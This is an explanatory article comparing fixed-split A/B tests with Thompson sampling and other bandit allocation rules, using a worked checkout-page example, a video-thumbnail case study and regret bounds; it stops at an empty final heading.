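# Thompson Sampling and Contextual Bandits Compared with Fixed-Split A/B Testing

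## Fixed splits, adaptive splits and the cost of a worse variant

An A/B test compares two or more versions of a product, called variants, by randomly assigning users to them. The variants might be two designs of a sign-up page. The outcome that the experimenter records for each user and hopes to increase, such as a purchase, is called the reward. In a fixed split, the experimenter sets the shares of users before the test, most often at half and half, and keeps them there until it ends. In adaptive allocation, the shares change during the test so that more users receive whichever variant is doing better so far. Most adaptive methods come from the multi-armed bandit problem in statistics, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds. Each machine, or arm, corresponds to a variant. Thompson sampling, the oldest of these methods, gives each new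 user a variant with a probability equal to the current chance that this variant is the best.

Suppose an online shop has two checkout pages. Variant A converts 10% of visitors into buyers, and variant B converts 12%. The shop does not know these rates, so it runs an experiment. It expects 20,000 visitors, during and after the test, before it replaces the page altogether. This total is called the horizon. The shop would make about 2,400 sales if every visitor saw B and about 2,000 if every visitor saw A, so the way it allocates visitors can change expected sales by at most 400.

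### The fixed 50/50 test

The shop could show A in March and B in April, but April's visitors may differ from March's in ways that nobody recorded. A coin flip for each visitor avoids this. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield gave two reasons for randomising, in a passage that the James Lind Library reprints. Randomisation limits the chance that the groups differ by more than a calculable amount in any respect, known or unknown, and that chance falls towards zero as the groups grow. It also lets the experimenter calculate how often luck alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

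Because of chance, two identical pages would almost never record exactly the same conversion rate, so the shop needs a threshold for the difference. By convention, it picks one that identical variants would cross in only 5% of tests. This 5% is the false positive rate, or significance level. Power is the chance of crossing the threshold when a real difference of a given size exists, and the usual target is 80%.

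Those two numbers fix the size of the test. Write p for the average of the two conversion rates (here 0.11), δ for the difference between them (0.02) and n for the number of users per variant. The observed gap between the groups scatters around the true one with a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). A gap between identical variants strays more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in 5% of tests, so the shop sets its threshold there. For the observed gap to clear that threshold 80% of the time, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So δ has to equal 2.80 standard errors, and solving for n gives

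n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

which is the formula for conversion rates in Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*. In the shop's case n is 2 × 0.11 × 0.89 × 7.84 / 0.0004, or about 3,840 users per variant and 7,680 in all. Practitioners often shorten the formula to n ≈ 16σ²/δ², where σ is the standard deviation of one user's reward. The 16 is 2 × 2.80², rounded up.

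The required sample size is proportional to 1/δ², so small differences need very large tests. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Power Analysis is Essential* that relative improvements in online tests are typically under 1% and rarely over 2 or 3%. The shop's move from 10% to 12% is a 20% relative improvement, which is much easier to detect. To detect a 1% relative improvement, from 10% to 10.1%, the shop would need about 1.4 million users per variant.

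Ignoring this arithmetic can produce misleading results. A marketing article reported that rounding the corners of web page elements raised click-through by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites with between 1.9 and 2.8 million users each. Click-through rose by 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none of the increases was statistically significant at the 5% level.

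The shop also has to choose n before the test starts and keep to it. Herbert Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, pointed out that an experimenter who keeps checking the data and stops as soon as the result crosses the threshold is certain to cross it eventually, even if the true effect is zero. The 5% false positive rate applies to a single look at a sample whose size was fixed in advance.

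### Regret, and why learning costs anything

During the test, 3,840 visitors see A. Each buys with probability 0.10 instead of 0.12, so the shop gives up 3,840 × 0.02, or about 77 sales, to find out which page is better. Experiments on farms and in factories cost money mainly because plots of land and test items do. Scott (2014), in *Multi-armed bandit experiments in the online service economy*, argues that online services are different because the users would have come anyway and changing a page costs almost nothing, which leaves the cost of serving some people a worse version.

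The name for this cost is regret: the expected reward lost by not having given every user the best variant. With N for the horizon, μ* for the mean reward of the best variant and Xₜ for the reward from user t, the definition is

regret = N × μ* − E[X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N]

With two variants, regret is δ times the expected number of users who receive the worse one. Showing B to everyone has zero regret, but requires already knowing that B is better. An even split across all 20,000 visitors has a regret of 200 sales. A test of 7,680 visitors followed by B for everyone else has a regret of 77. If the gap falls short of significance, as it will one time in five, and the shop keeps A, it loses another 246 sales on the remaining 12,320 visitors.

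A smaller difference between variants means fewer lost sales per user on the worse page, but the test needs so many more users that it loses more sales in total. The test that could detect a rise from 10% to 10.1% would lose about 1,400 sales, compared with 77 for the much larger difference between A and B.

A shop that always shows the page that has done better so far may never discover that the other page is better. Suppose that after 50 visitors to each page, A has six sales and B has five, which could easily happen even if B is better. If the shop then shows only A, it collects no more data on B. Giving a user a variant partly to learn about it, rather than because it now looks best, is exploration, and giving the user the variant that looks best is exploitation. Every allocation rule mixes the two. The fixed test explores until the 7,680th visitor and exploits from then on, so the chapter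 *Bandits* classes it as a bandit policy in its own right, "explore-then-commit". An adaptive rule blends the two, so the assignment probability, the chance at the moment of allocation that a user will receive a given variant, moves away from one half as evidence builds up.

A plain bandit treats all visitors alike. It looks for the single variant with the highest average reward, and at any given moment every visitor faces the same assignment probabilities. In a contextual bandit, the shop first observes the visitor's context, such as age, country or past purchases, and then applies a policy, a rule that maps the context to a variant or to probabilities over variants. Suppose half the shop's visitors use phones and convert at 8% on A and 14% on B, while the other half use desktop computers and convert at 12% on A and 10% on B. The averages are still 10% and 12%, so the best a plain bandit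 can do is show everyone B and make 2,400 sales. A policy that sends phone users to B and desktop users to A would make 2,600. However, the shop now has to learn four conversion rates instead of two, each from fewer visitors.

### Three goals that call for different designs

Whether the shop should use an adaptive test depends on its goal, which may be to make as many sales as possible during the test, to end up with the better page, or to learn how much better that page is. An allocation that is excellent for one of these goals can be poor for another.

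Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, use two medical examples to distinguish results during a trial from the quality of the final choice. In a trial for a severe disease, the participants are themselves patients and a wrong treatment can do serious harm, so the aim is to minimize total regret over everyone treated. A company comparing formulas for a skin cream cares only about the one it eventually sells. Its loss is the gap between the best formula and the one it picked, which the bandit literature calls simple regret.

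Picking the better page takes fewer visitors than reliably reaching statistical significance. If the shop showed each page to only 1,000 visitors and adopted whichever sold more, it would choose B about 92% of the time, while the conventional test at that size has only about 30% power. The significance threshold limits how often the test declares a difference where none exists. That protection matters less to a shop that can switch pages for free than to one that finds switching expensive.

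For three or more variants, Bubeck and colleagues proved that the smaller the regret a rule guarantees during the test, the larger the simple regret it risks at the end. A rule with very low regret shows the inferior variants to too few users to reliably rule out a mistake about them. In large enough tests, an even split is therefore hard to beat for choosing the best variant. In tests of small or moderate size, however, some reward-seeking rules chose better than an even split in their analysis and simulations.

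Measuring the difference is the most demanding goal. Suppose the shop must rebuild its payment system to keep B, and wants to know whether the extra sales will cover the cost. After 3,840 visitors per variant, the 95% confidence interval around the estimated gap is about 1.4 percentage points either way. An estimate of 2 points is compatible with a true gap anywhere from 0.6 to 3.4 points, and the rebuild may well be worthwhile at the top of that range but not at the bottom. Narrowing the interval to half a point either way would take about 30,000 visitors per variant, three times the shop's horizon.

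Sending more visitors to the better variant reduces regret but makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the shop sends 90% of its 7,680 test visitors to B. Only 768 see A, and the regret drops from 77 sales to about 15. But the standard error of the estimated difference grows by two thirds, so the test is only as precise as an even split of roughly 2,800 visitors. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (Lin, Ham and Bojinov, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which every user gets the best variant and regret is zero, but there are no observations of the other variants for comparison. *Beyond ATE* (2025) proves that, for any adaptive rule, a limit on regret also limits how accurately the experimenter can estimate effects that differ between kinds of user.

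Adaptive allocation reduces precision when it aims to maximize reward, but it can also be designed to improve precision. A given number of users yields the most precise comparison when they are divided in proportion to the standard deviations of the variants' rewards. Robbins noted in 1952 that an experimenter who doesn't know those standard deviations can estimate them from a preliminary sample and then adjust the split. Lin and colleagues show that this approach can beat an even split at modest sample sizes when the variability of rewards differs enough between variants. For the shop it would make almost no difference, since the ideal division between A and B is about 48 to 52.

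### From patients to web pages

Adaptive allocation began in medicine. In 1933 William R. Thompson of Yale University considered two treatments with unknown success rates and proposed assigning the next patient to each treatment with a probability equal to the chance, given the results so far, that it was the better one. The review *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020) describes this as apparently the first adaptive design. Thompson wanted to avoid making no distinction between the treatments up to some point and then rejecting one entirely, much as a modern A/B test does.

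Two years later Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, tried the rule out with ball bearings shaken in the lid of a cardboard box. In one set of four runs, the worse treatment always failed and the better one failed half the time. Of 40 imaginary patients in each run, the worse treatment went to 5, 9, 7 and 5, where an even split would have given it to 20. When the failure rates were closer, at 75% and 50%, the worse treatment went to 23 and 14 patients out of 100 in two runs. In these tiny simulations, the rule gave the worse treatment to fewer patients than an even split would have, but the number varied a good deal from run to run.

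The problem then became known as difficult. Scott repeats statistician Peter Whittle's joke that it so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage. Robbins's 1952 paper gave the problem the form that later work adopted. A player has two coins of unknown bias, earns a dollar for every head, and wants the largest expected total. Robbins stated explicitly that the player is not trying to estimate how much the coins differ or to test whether they differ at all.

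His simplest rule was to keep a coin after a head and switch after a tail. In the long run, not knowing which coin is better loses at most about 17 cents per toss under this rule, whatever the coins, whereas picking one at random and sticking with it can lose 50. On the shop's rates, however, the rule would be nearly useless. Almost nine visitors in ten buy nothing on either page, so it would switch constantly, show A to 49.4% of visitors and save about 2 of the 200 sales that an even split loses over the whole horizon. This rule uses only the last result, but Robbins also described one that uses them all. It plays the coin with the better average so far, except at certain preset tosses, increasingly rare, when each coin gets a turn regardless. Under that rule, the average loss per toss shrinks to zero for any two coins.

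Companies adopted these ideas when they began to experiment on their own websites, where results arrive within minutes or days and allocation can be changed in software. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) describes a test that Netflix ran on its sign-up page in Italy for about two months, with about 125,000 visitors. One version stated clearly that Netflix accepts Postepay, a popular Italian prepaid card, and the other left this out. Netflix allocated visitors with a variant of Thompson sampling because it believed that moving quickly towards the better page would bring in the most subscribers.

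## Running Thompson sampling step by step

Thompson sampling estimates each variant's conversion rate and the uncertainty of that estimate, and uses both to set the variant's share of traffic. When the reward is a yes or a no, such as "bought" or "did not buy", the usual version needs only two counters per variant. Kim (2026) notes in *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling* that this version is the default in tutorials and on experimentation platforms such as Optimizely and LaunchDarkly.

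### The algorithm for yes-or-no rewards

The shop does not know A's conversion rate, so it describes its uncertainty with a probability distribution, a curve over all rates from 0 to 100% that is higher over more plausible rates. The curve is called the prior before any data come in and the posterior afterward. For yes-or-no rewards, the convenient choice is the Beta distribution, with parameters α and β. Its height at a rate θ is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1), its mean is α/(α+β), and it gets narrower as α+β grows. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every rate is equally plausible.

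The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start every variant at Beta(1, 1).
2. When a visitor arrives, draw one random rate from each variant's current distribution.
3. Show the visitor the variant with the highest draw.
4. If the visitor buys, add 1 to that variant's α. If not, add 1 to its β. Then return to step 2.

Bayes' rule updates a page's Beta(α, β) prior by adding 1 to α for each visitor who buys and 1 to β for each who doesn't. If the page's true rate is θ, the chance of seeing y sales from n visitors is proportional to θ^y × (1−θ)^(n−y). Multiplying the prior by this expression adds y to the exponent of θ and n−y to the exponent of 1−θ, so the posterior is Beta(α+y, β+n−y).

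Step 2 draws a plausible conversion rate for each page, not a simulated purchase decision. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes confusing the two as a common misunderstanding. If the shop simulated one purchase decision per page, both pages would usually come up "no purchase", and the comparison would be little better than random, however much data the shop had.

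The four steps send each visitor to B with a probability equal to the chance that B is the better page, without ever calculating that chance. Suppose the two posteriors describe 100 equally plausible worlds, each with its own pair of conversion rates, and B is better in 84 of them. Drawing one rate from each posterior is equivalent to picking one of these worlds at random, and the visitor sees the page that is better in that world. The visitor therefore has an 84% chance of seeing B. The same argument holds for real posterior curves, which describe infinitely many worlds.

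As Scott points out, a shop that updates its data once a day can simulate several thousand pairs of draws, count how often each page has the higher draw, and use those fractions as the next day's traffic shares. It then doesn't need a new draw for every visitor.

### Three batches by hand

Suppose the shop updates after every 1,000 visitors and splits the first 1,000 evenly. A sells to 50 of its 500 visitors and B to 60 of its 500, which matches their true rates of 10% and 12%. The posteriors are Beta(51, 451) for A and Beta(61, 441) for B.

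With this much data, a normal curve can approximate the chance that B is better. The variance of a Beta distribution with mean m is m(1−m)/(α+β+1). A's posterior has a mean of 10.16% and a standard deviation of 1.35 percentage points, and B's has a mean of 12.15% and a standard deviation of 1.46 points. The gap between the means is 1.99 points, and its standard deviation is √(1.35² + 1.46²), or 1.98 points, so the gap is 1.00 standard deviations above zero. This gives B an 84% chance of being better, so B gets about 84% of the second batch.

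So about 840 of the next 1,000 visitors see B and 160 see A. If both pages keep selling at their true rates, A adds 16 sales and B adds about 101. The chance that B is better rises to a little over 90%, so only about 96 visitors in the third batch see A.

| Batch | Visitors to A | Visitors to B | Sales on A | Sales on B | Chance afterwards that B is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 60 | 84% |
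| 2 | 160 | 840 | 16 | 101 | 90% |
| 3 | 96 | 904 | 10 | 108 | 93% |

In all, about 756 visitors see A, compared with 1,500 under an even split. At 0.02 lost sales per visitor who sees A, the shop loses about 15 sales instead of 30.

The second batch is as large as the first but changes the odds less, because most of the shop's remaining uncertainty about the gap comes from A, and A received only 160 of the new visitors. As the odds against A grow, Thompson sampling sends it fewer visitors and so collects less of the data that would reduce that uncertainty.

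### When the first batch misleads

The table assumes that every batch matches the true rates exactly, but real batches vary. With 500 visitors per page, the observed gap has a standard error of almost 2 points around its true value of 2 points. In about 16% of runs (counting a tie as half), A is ahead after the first batch even though B is better, and Thompson sampling sends most of the next batch to the worse page.

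Suppose A happens to make 57 sales in the first batch and B makes 52. The chance that A is better is then 69%, so about 690 visitors in the second batch go to A. If both pages then sell at their true rates, A's overall conversion rate falls to 10.6% (126 sales from 1,190 visitors) and B's rises to 11.0% (89 from 810). B now has a 62% chance of being better, so it gets more of the third batch. Over the three batches, about 1,570 visitors see A, slightly more than under an even split.

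The run corrects itself because visitors sent to the worse page also produce the data that reveal the mistake. B also kept 31% of the visitors while it was behind, which helped. A larger fluke would have taken longer to undo because B would have received fewer visitors.

Bad runs also raise the average number of visitors who see A. A's share of the second batch is 16% in the hand-worked run, so luck can lower it by at most 16 points but can raise it to nearly the whole batch. Averaged over many repetitions, A is shown to about 240 visitors in the second batch and 160 in the third, which makes about 900 with the 500 from the first. A shop that plans around the hand-worked run will overestimate what it saves.

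Thompson sampling can also produce a lopsided split when the two pages are identical. After the first batch, the calculated chance that B is better would be about equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 100%, so one run in five would send more than 90% of the second batch to one page. *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2021) describes this instability for variants with equal rates. Seeing most of the traffic go to B is therefore weak evidence that B is better.

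### Choosing the prior

With 500 visitors per page, the flat prior barely changes the estimates. Beta(1, 1) works like adding two imaginary visitors, one of whom bought, which moves A's estimate from 10% to 10.16%.

The flat prior can send a new variant most of the traffic. Suppose the shop adds a third page, C, after the first batch and starts it at Beta(1, 1). A draw for C is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, and it beats both other pages whenever it lands above roughly 12%. So about 88% of the second batch would go to a page that nobody has tried. If the shop updated after every visitor, C's early failures would quickly reduce its share, but with batches of 1,000, about 880 people would see C before the first correction.

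An informed prior avoids this. If earlier checkout pages have converted at an average rate μ, and the shop wants that history to count as much as N imaginary visitors, it sets

α = μ × N and β = (1 − μ) × N

With an average of 11% and a weight of 100 visitors, the prior is Beta(11, 89). Page C would then receive about a third of the second batch. Starting A and B from this prior too would hardly change the worked example. After the first batch, B's chance of being better would be 82% instead of 84%, because the shared prior pulls both estimates slightly towards 11%.

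Russo and colleagues simulated the benefit of informed priors for three banner ads. They drew the true click rates from Beta distributions with averages of about 2%, 1% and 0.5%, then ran Thompson sampling with those distributions as priors and again with flat priors. The flat priors led to more regret because the algorithm used its early traffic to rule out unrealistic click rates.

An informed prior can do harm when it is both confident and wrong. Suppose the shop's designers are sure that A is better and give A a prior of 12% and B a prior of 10%, each weighted as if it came from 2,000 visitors. The first batch again brings 60 sales for B and 50 for A. The calculated chance that B is better is only about 9%, so about 91% of the second batch goes to A. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, proved for a simplified case that the worst-case regret is proportional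 to 1/√p, where p is the probability that a poor prior gives to what is actually true. Cutting p from 25% to 1% multiplies that worst case by five. According to *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025), the loss per user may never shrink to zero with the worst combinations of prior and true rates, because the algorithm hardly ever tries the best variant.

The prior's weight N needs more caution than its average μ, because a small N lets a few hundred real visitors override a bad guess. A reasonable default is to give every variant the same prior, with μ based on past results and N far smaller than the number of visitors in the first batch, and to favour one variant only when data justify it.

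### Batch size and how hard to lean

Textbook Thompson sampling updates after every user, but companies seldom do this. According to *Adaptive Experimentation at Scale* (2023), engineering difficulties and weak incentives keep even well-equipped online platforms from reallocating traffic continuously, and typical adaptive experiments change the traffic split only a few times.

The worse page is more likely to be ahead after a small first batch than after a large one. If the shop updated after 100 visitors instead of 1,000, A, the worse page, would be ahead in about 37% of runs. But the update would shift traffic only slightly. With five sales for A and six for B, the chance that B is better is 62%, and the next 100 visitors would revise that estimate. With a first batch of 4,000, A would be ahead in only 2% of runs, but 2,000 people would have seen it by then. Because Thompson sampling shifts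 traffic only slightly when the evidence is weak, frequent updates do little harm, and the main argument against them is engineering effort.

*Asymptotic Performance of Thompson Sampling in the Batched Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves that updating in batches keeps the same long-run growth rate of regret as updating instantly, provided the number of batches grows faster than the logarithm of the number of users. The natural logarithm of the shop's 20,000 users is about 10, which suggests that dozens of updates would be ample, but the theorem concerns very long tests and guarantees nothing for a test of this size.

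The shop can also give the leading variant a larger or smaller share of traffic than its probability of being best. Scott suggests raising each variant's probability to a power γ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. After the first batch the probabilities are 84% and 16%. With γ = 0.5 the split becomes 70/30, and with γ = 2 it becomes 97/3. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, Chapelle and Li similarly made their simulated allocation greedier by narrowing the posteriors before drawing from them. Average regret often fell, but in some runs it became very large, because a greedier rule takes longer to recover from an unlucky start.

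That room for adjustment exists because Thompson sampling is a heuristic, not derived by solving for the allocation that loses the fewest sales. In *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025) built a benchmark policy with dynamic programming, which plans ahead, unlike Thompson sampling. In simulations with two variants, the benchmark had substantially lower regret than Thompson sampling, and revising Thompson sampling once toward the benchmark closed much of the gap.

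Thompson sampling doesn't account for how many users are left, which is a weakness near the end of a test. If the shop is going to replace its checkout page after visitor 20,000, it can't use anything it learns from the last batch, so it should show those visitors the current leader. Thompson sampling keeps exploring anyway. Russo and colleagues make the same point about a gambler with time for only a few more plays, who does better by staying with a good machine than by looking for a slightly better one.

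### Rewards that are not yes or no

B might convert more visitors than A but bring in smaller orders. If the shop cares about revenue, it should use revenue as the reward. The Beta counters then no longer fit directly, because they only record whether each visitor converted.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a fix for any reward with a known upper limit, which is to rescale the reward to lie between 0 and 1, toss a coin that comes up heads with that probability, and record heads as a success and tails as a failure. If the limit is $200, a $50 order becomes a coin with a 25% chance of heads. The coin's average result equals the average rescaled reward, so the better page remains the better page. But the coin toss adds noise, and a few very large orders can force the limit so high that ordinary orders rarely produce heads.

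The alternative is to model the average reward with a normal distribution. Suppose the shop's current belief about a page's average revenue per visitor has mean m and variance s², and that revenue varies between visitors with variance τ². After a visitor spends r, the updates that Qu and colleagues give are

new mean = (m/s² + r/τ²) / (1/s² + 1/τ²)

new variance = 1 / (1/s² + 1/τ²)

The new mean is a weighted average of the old belief and the new observation, with more weight on whichever is more precise. The rest of the algorithm stays the same. It draws one value per page, shows the page with the highest draw, and updates the belief about that page. If revenue per visitor has a standard deviation of $20, then 500 visitors narrow the belief about a page's average to about $0.90 either way. The shop has to supply τ, and if it sets τ too low, the posteriors narrow too fast and the algorithm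 shifts traffic on too little evidence. *Only Pay for What Is Uncertain* (2023) describes a version that gives each variant its own τ, which helps when some variants have noisier rewards than others.

### Always serving the leader, and upper confidence bounds

The simplest alternative to Thompson sampling is the greedy rule, which always shows the variant with the best average so far and can therefore settle permanently on a worse one. A common fix, called ε-greedy, shows a random variant to a small fixed share of users and the leader to everyone else. Russo and colleagues compare the rules using three variants, with 600 successes in 1,000 trials, 400 in 1,000, and 2 in 5. The greedy rule always picks the first. The ε-greedy rule explores the second and third equally often, although the second has almost no chance of being best. Thompson sampling picks the three with probabilities of about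 82%, 0% and 18%, so its exploration goes to the third variant, which might still turn out to be better than the first.

Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rules explore without randomness. They calculate an optimistic estimate for each variant, which is its average so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and show the variant with the highest estimate. A variant can therefore win because it is doing well or because few users have seen it. In one standard form the bonus is √(1.5 ln t / n), where t is the number of users so far and n is the number who saw this variant. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* also describes a Bayesian version that uses a high percentile of the posterior as the optimistic estimate, whereas Thompson sampling draws a value from the posterior at random.

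UCB rules work smoothly when results arrive after every user, because each result changes the totals slightly and the variants take turns. When results arrive in batches, the rules swing from one variant to another. After the shop's first batch, the bonus is 14.4 points for both pages, so the totals are 24.4% for A and 26.4% for B, and all 1,000 visitors in the second batch see B. B's bonus then shrinks, which lowers its total to 20.7%, while A's total rises to 25.1%, so the whole third batch sees A. After three batches, 1,500 visitors have seen A, the worse page, as many as under an even split. The tighter bound that Chapelle and Li used swings the same way on these numbers.

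Chapelle and Li measured how delayed feedback affects regret in a simulation that ran for a million steps with ten items, some of which were retired and replaced by new ones. When feedback arrived after every step, regret was 24,145 for UCB and 9,105 for Thompson sampling. When it arrived only once every 1,000 steps, the figures were 226,220 and 59,256. Regret rose for both methods, but UCB's went from 2.7 times Thompson sampling's to 3.8 times. Wu and Wager (2022) found the same pattern with 20 variants in *Thompson Sampling with Unrestricted Delays*. Thompson sampling and the UCB-style methods performed similarly with no delay, and Thompson sampling's advantage grew as the delay got longer.

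How Thompson sampling compares with the bonus method depends on the size of the bonus, which the user chooses. Russo and colleagues simulated a system that recommends lists of items and tried a range of bonus sizes. With 1,000 items to choose from, Thompson sampling had a regret of about 72, against 1,223 for the standard bonus and 115 for the best one they found. With 50 items, the best-tuned bonus had a lower regret than Thompson sampling, at 160 against 183. Thompson sampling needed no such tuning, whereas finding the best bonus took many runs of the simulation, which a shop with one live test cannot do.

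UCB has one clear advantage over Thompson sampling when two variants are equally good. *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* proves that standard UCB rules eventually divide the traffic evenly between them, avoiding the lopsided runs of Thompson sampling. But at any given moment a UCB rule assigns each variant with probability 0 or 1, which makes the data harder to analyse afterwards.

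### Google's thumbnails for short videos

*Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (Han, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by Google engineers that picks thumbnails for billions of short videos on a major platform. Many people upload videos without choosing a thumbnail, and the platform used to show a frame from the middle of the video. The new system cuts each video into equal segments, discards blurred frames, and scores the rest with an image-quality model trained largely on successful thumbnails that creators had picked. The best-scoring frame from each segment becomes a candidate, which gives fewer than ten per video. The system then runs a separate Thompson sampling test for each video, counting a success when a person settles in to watch and a failure when they skip or ignore the video.

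Han and colleagues preferred Thompson sampling to UCB because views and skips pass through a logging system before the counters change, and a popular video can attract many viewers in the meantime. Under UCB, all of those viewers would get the same frame, just as the shop's whole second batch got page B. Thompson sampling makes new random draws for each request, so viewers see a mixture of frames even before the counters update. The team never ran UCB on the platform, citing the same logging delay, so the case against UCB relies on this reasoning and on simulations like those of Chapelle and Li.

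The quality scores also supply the priors. The system sorts candidate frames into buckets by score and looks up each bucket's past average success rate. It puts that average and a chosen number of imaginary views into the α and β formulas that the shop used for page C. For example, a bucket with a past success rate of 30% and a weight of 20 views would start its frames at Beta(6, 14). The first viewers of a new video are then more likely to see frames with high scores, but the other frames still have a chance of being shown.

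The initial launch, however, used flat priors, so that the team would have a clean baseline for later changes. To measure the bandits' effect, the team ran an ordinary fixed-split test. It randomly assigned some users to the new system and others to the old middle frame, waited some weeks, and compared the two groups over the latest seven days. The measures in the table count only visits that led to longer viewing or to signs of approval such as likes.

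| Change tested | Compared with | Click-through rate | Visits | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, flat priors | Middle frame | +1.72% | +0.78% | +3.23% |
| Random candidate frame | Middle frame | −0.86% | −0.33% | −0.97% |
| Random candidate frame | Thompson sampling | −1.79% | −0.86% | −2.97% |
| Quality-based priors and extra weight on recent rewards | Thompson sampling, flat priors | +0.11% | +0.10% | +0.16% |

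Random serving did worse than the old middle frame on every measure, so the typical candidate was slightly worse than the frame it replaced, even after the quality model had filtered out the poor ones. The gain came from finding the candidate that viewers preferred for each video. An even split among the candidates would have done as badly as random serving for as long as the test ran.

Nearly all the measured gain came before Han and colleagues added the quality-based priors, which they present as the system's central innovation. The priors and the recency weighting together added about a tenth of a percent to click-through, and the gain in engagement was too small to distinguish from zero. Because the team tested the two changes together, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the priors. The gains appeared mostly on newly uploaded videos, where a prior should matter most,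 because the data from thousands of views outweigh a video's starting counts.

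## What the regret guarantees promise

The worked example in the last section covers one pair of pages over a few thousand visitors. A regret guarantee is a theorem about how fast a rule's regret grows as the horizon N gets longer, and it holds for a whole class of problems. With any number of variants, regret is a sum over the worse ones:

regret = Σ Δₐ × E[Nₐ]

Here Δₐ is the gap between variant a and the best variant, and E[Nₐ] is the expected number of visitors who see variant a. With two pages, the sum has one term, so every guarantee concerns how many visitors see A.

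A permanent even split loses 200 sales by visitor 20,000 and 100,000 by visitor ten million. This regret is linear, so doubling the number of visitors doubles the loss. By visitor 20,000 the observed gap is typically about 4.5 standard errors from zero, but the split still sends half of visitors to A because its allocation doesn't depend on the results.

### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a limit on how slowly regret can grow. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, give it in this form for yes-or-no rewards. For every worse variant a, as N tends to infinity,

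E[Nₐ] / ln N is eventually at least 1 / D(μₐ, μ*)

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

In the long run, at least about ln N / D(μₐ, μ*) of N users see variant a, where μₐ is the true rate of variant a and μ* is the true rate of the best variant. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p, q) measures how much evidence one user provides, on average, that a variant's true rate is p rather than q. It is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between the two rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of users who must see the worse variant.

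The bound applies only to consistent rules, meaning those whose regret, whatever the true rates are, eventually grows more slowly than any positive power of N, however small. Without this condition the bound would be false. For example, "always show B" has no regret when B is better, but it isn't consistent because its regret grows in proportion to N when A is better.

The logarithm arises because the rule must keep regret low whichever page is better. Suppose A converts 10% and B converts 12%, and imagine a second world in which B is unchanged but A converts slightly more than 12%. Only visits to A can distinguish the two worlds. After n of them, the chance that A would have done this badly in the second world is about e^(−nD). If the rule then stops showing A and the second world is the real one, nearly all N visitors get the worse page. To keep the regret in that world small, the rule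 has to reduce the chance of this mistake to about 1 in N. Setting e^(−nD) equal to 1/N gives n = ln N / D.

This argument fails if the shop knows in advance that the better page converts at exactly 12%, because the second world is then impossible. In that case, according to *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016), some rules keep regret below a fixed ceiling forever.

### What Thompson sampling achieves

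More than 25 years after Lai and Robbins published their limit, nobody had shown whether Thompson sampling reached it. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) gave the first logarithmic bound on its regret. For two variants with gap Δ, the bound is a constant times (ln N / Δ + 1/Δ³). With the shop's gap of 0.02, 1/Δ³ alone is 125,000, but the shop would lose at most 400 sales by showing everyone A, so the bound establishes how fast regret grows but is no use for forecasting the shop's loss.

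Kaufmann and colleagues then closed the gap for yes-or-no rewards. They proved that the regret of Thompson sampling with a flat prior is at most

(1 + ε) × Σ Δₐ (ln N + ln ln N) / D(μₐ, μ*) + C

for any ε above zero. C depends on ε and the true rates but not on N, so for very long horizons the leading term matches Lai and Robbins. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, reached the same leading term by a simpler argument. They also answered a question that Chapelle and Li had posed about the worst case.

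The worst case matters because the bounds above depend on the gap Δ, which the shop doesn't know. Telling two pages apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² visitors, each adding Δ to the regret, for a total of about 1/Δ. The regret also can't exceed Δ × N. These two limits are equal when Δ is about 1/√N, which makes the regret about √N. Garivier and colleagues re-derive an earlier result that, for any rule choosing among K variants, some set of rates produces a regret of at least √(KN)/20, as long as N is at least K. Agrawal and Goyal proved that Thompson sampling's regret is at most a constant times √(KN ln N), which exceeds that lower bound only by a constant factor and the slowly growing √(ln N).

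For the shop, the lower limit is 10 sales. The upper limit is about 630 times an unstated constant, so it doesn't help with forecasting either. The theorem does establish that the loss per visitor shrinks towards zero, whatever the rates are.

A test of preset length followed by a permanent choice has a weaker worst-case guarantee. If the test shows each page to n visitors, a large gap adds about n to the regret, while a gap of around 1/√n is too small for the test to detect reliably and adds about N/√n afterwards. Setting n to about N^(2/3) balances the two, and the worst-case regret is then of the same order. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) includes an exercise to prove that no such test can do better. When the horizon grows a hundredfold, the worst-case regret of these tests grows about 22-fold, compared with little more than tenfold for Thompson sampling. An adaptive rule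 does better because it can stop exploring early when the gap is large.

### The bound applied to the shop

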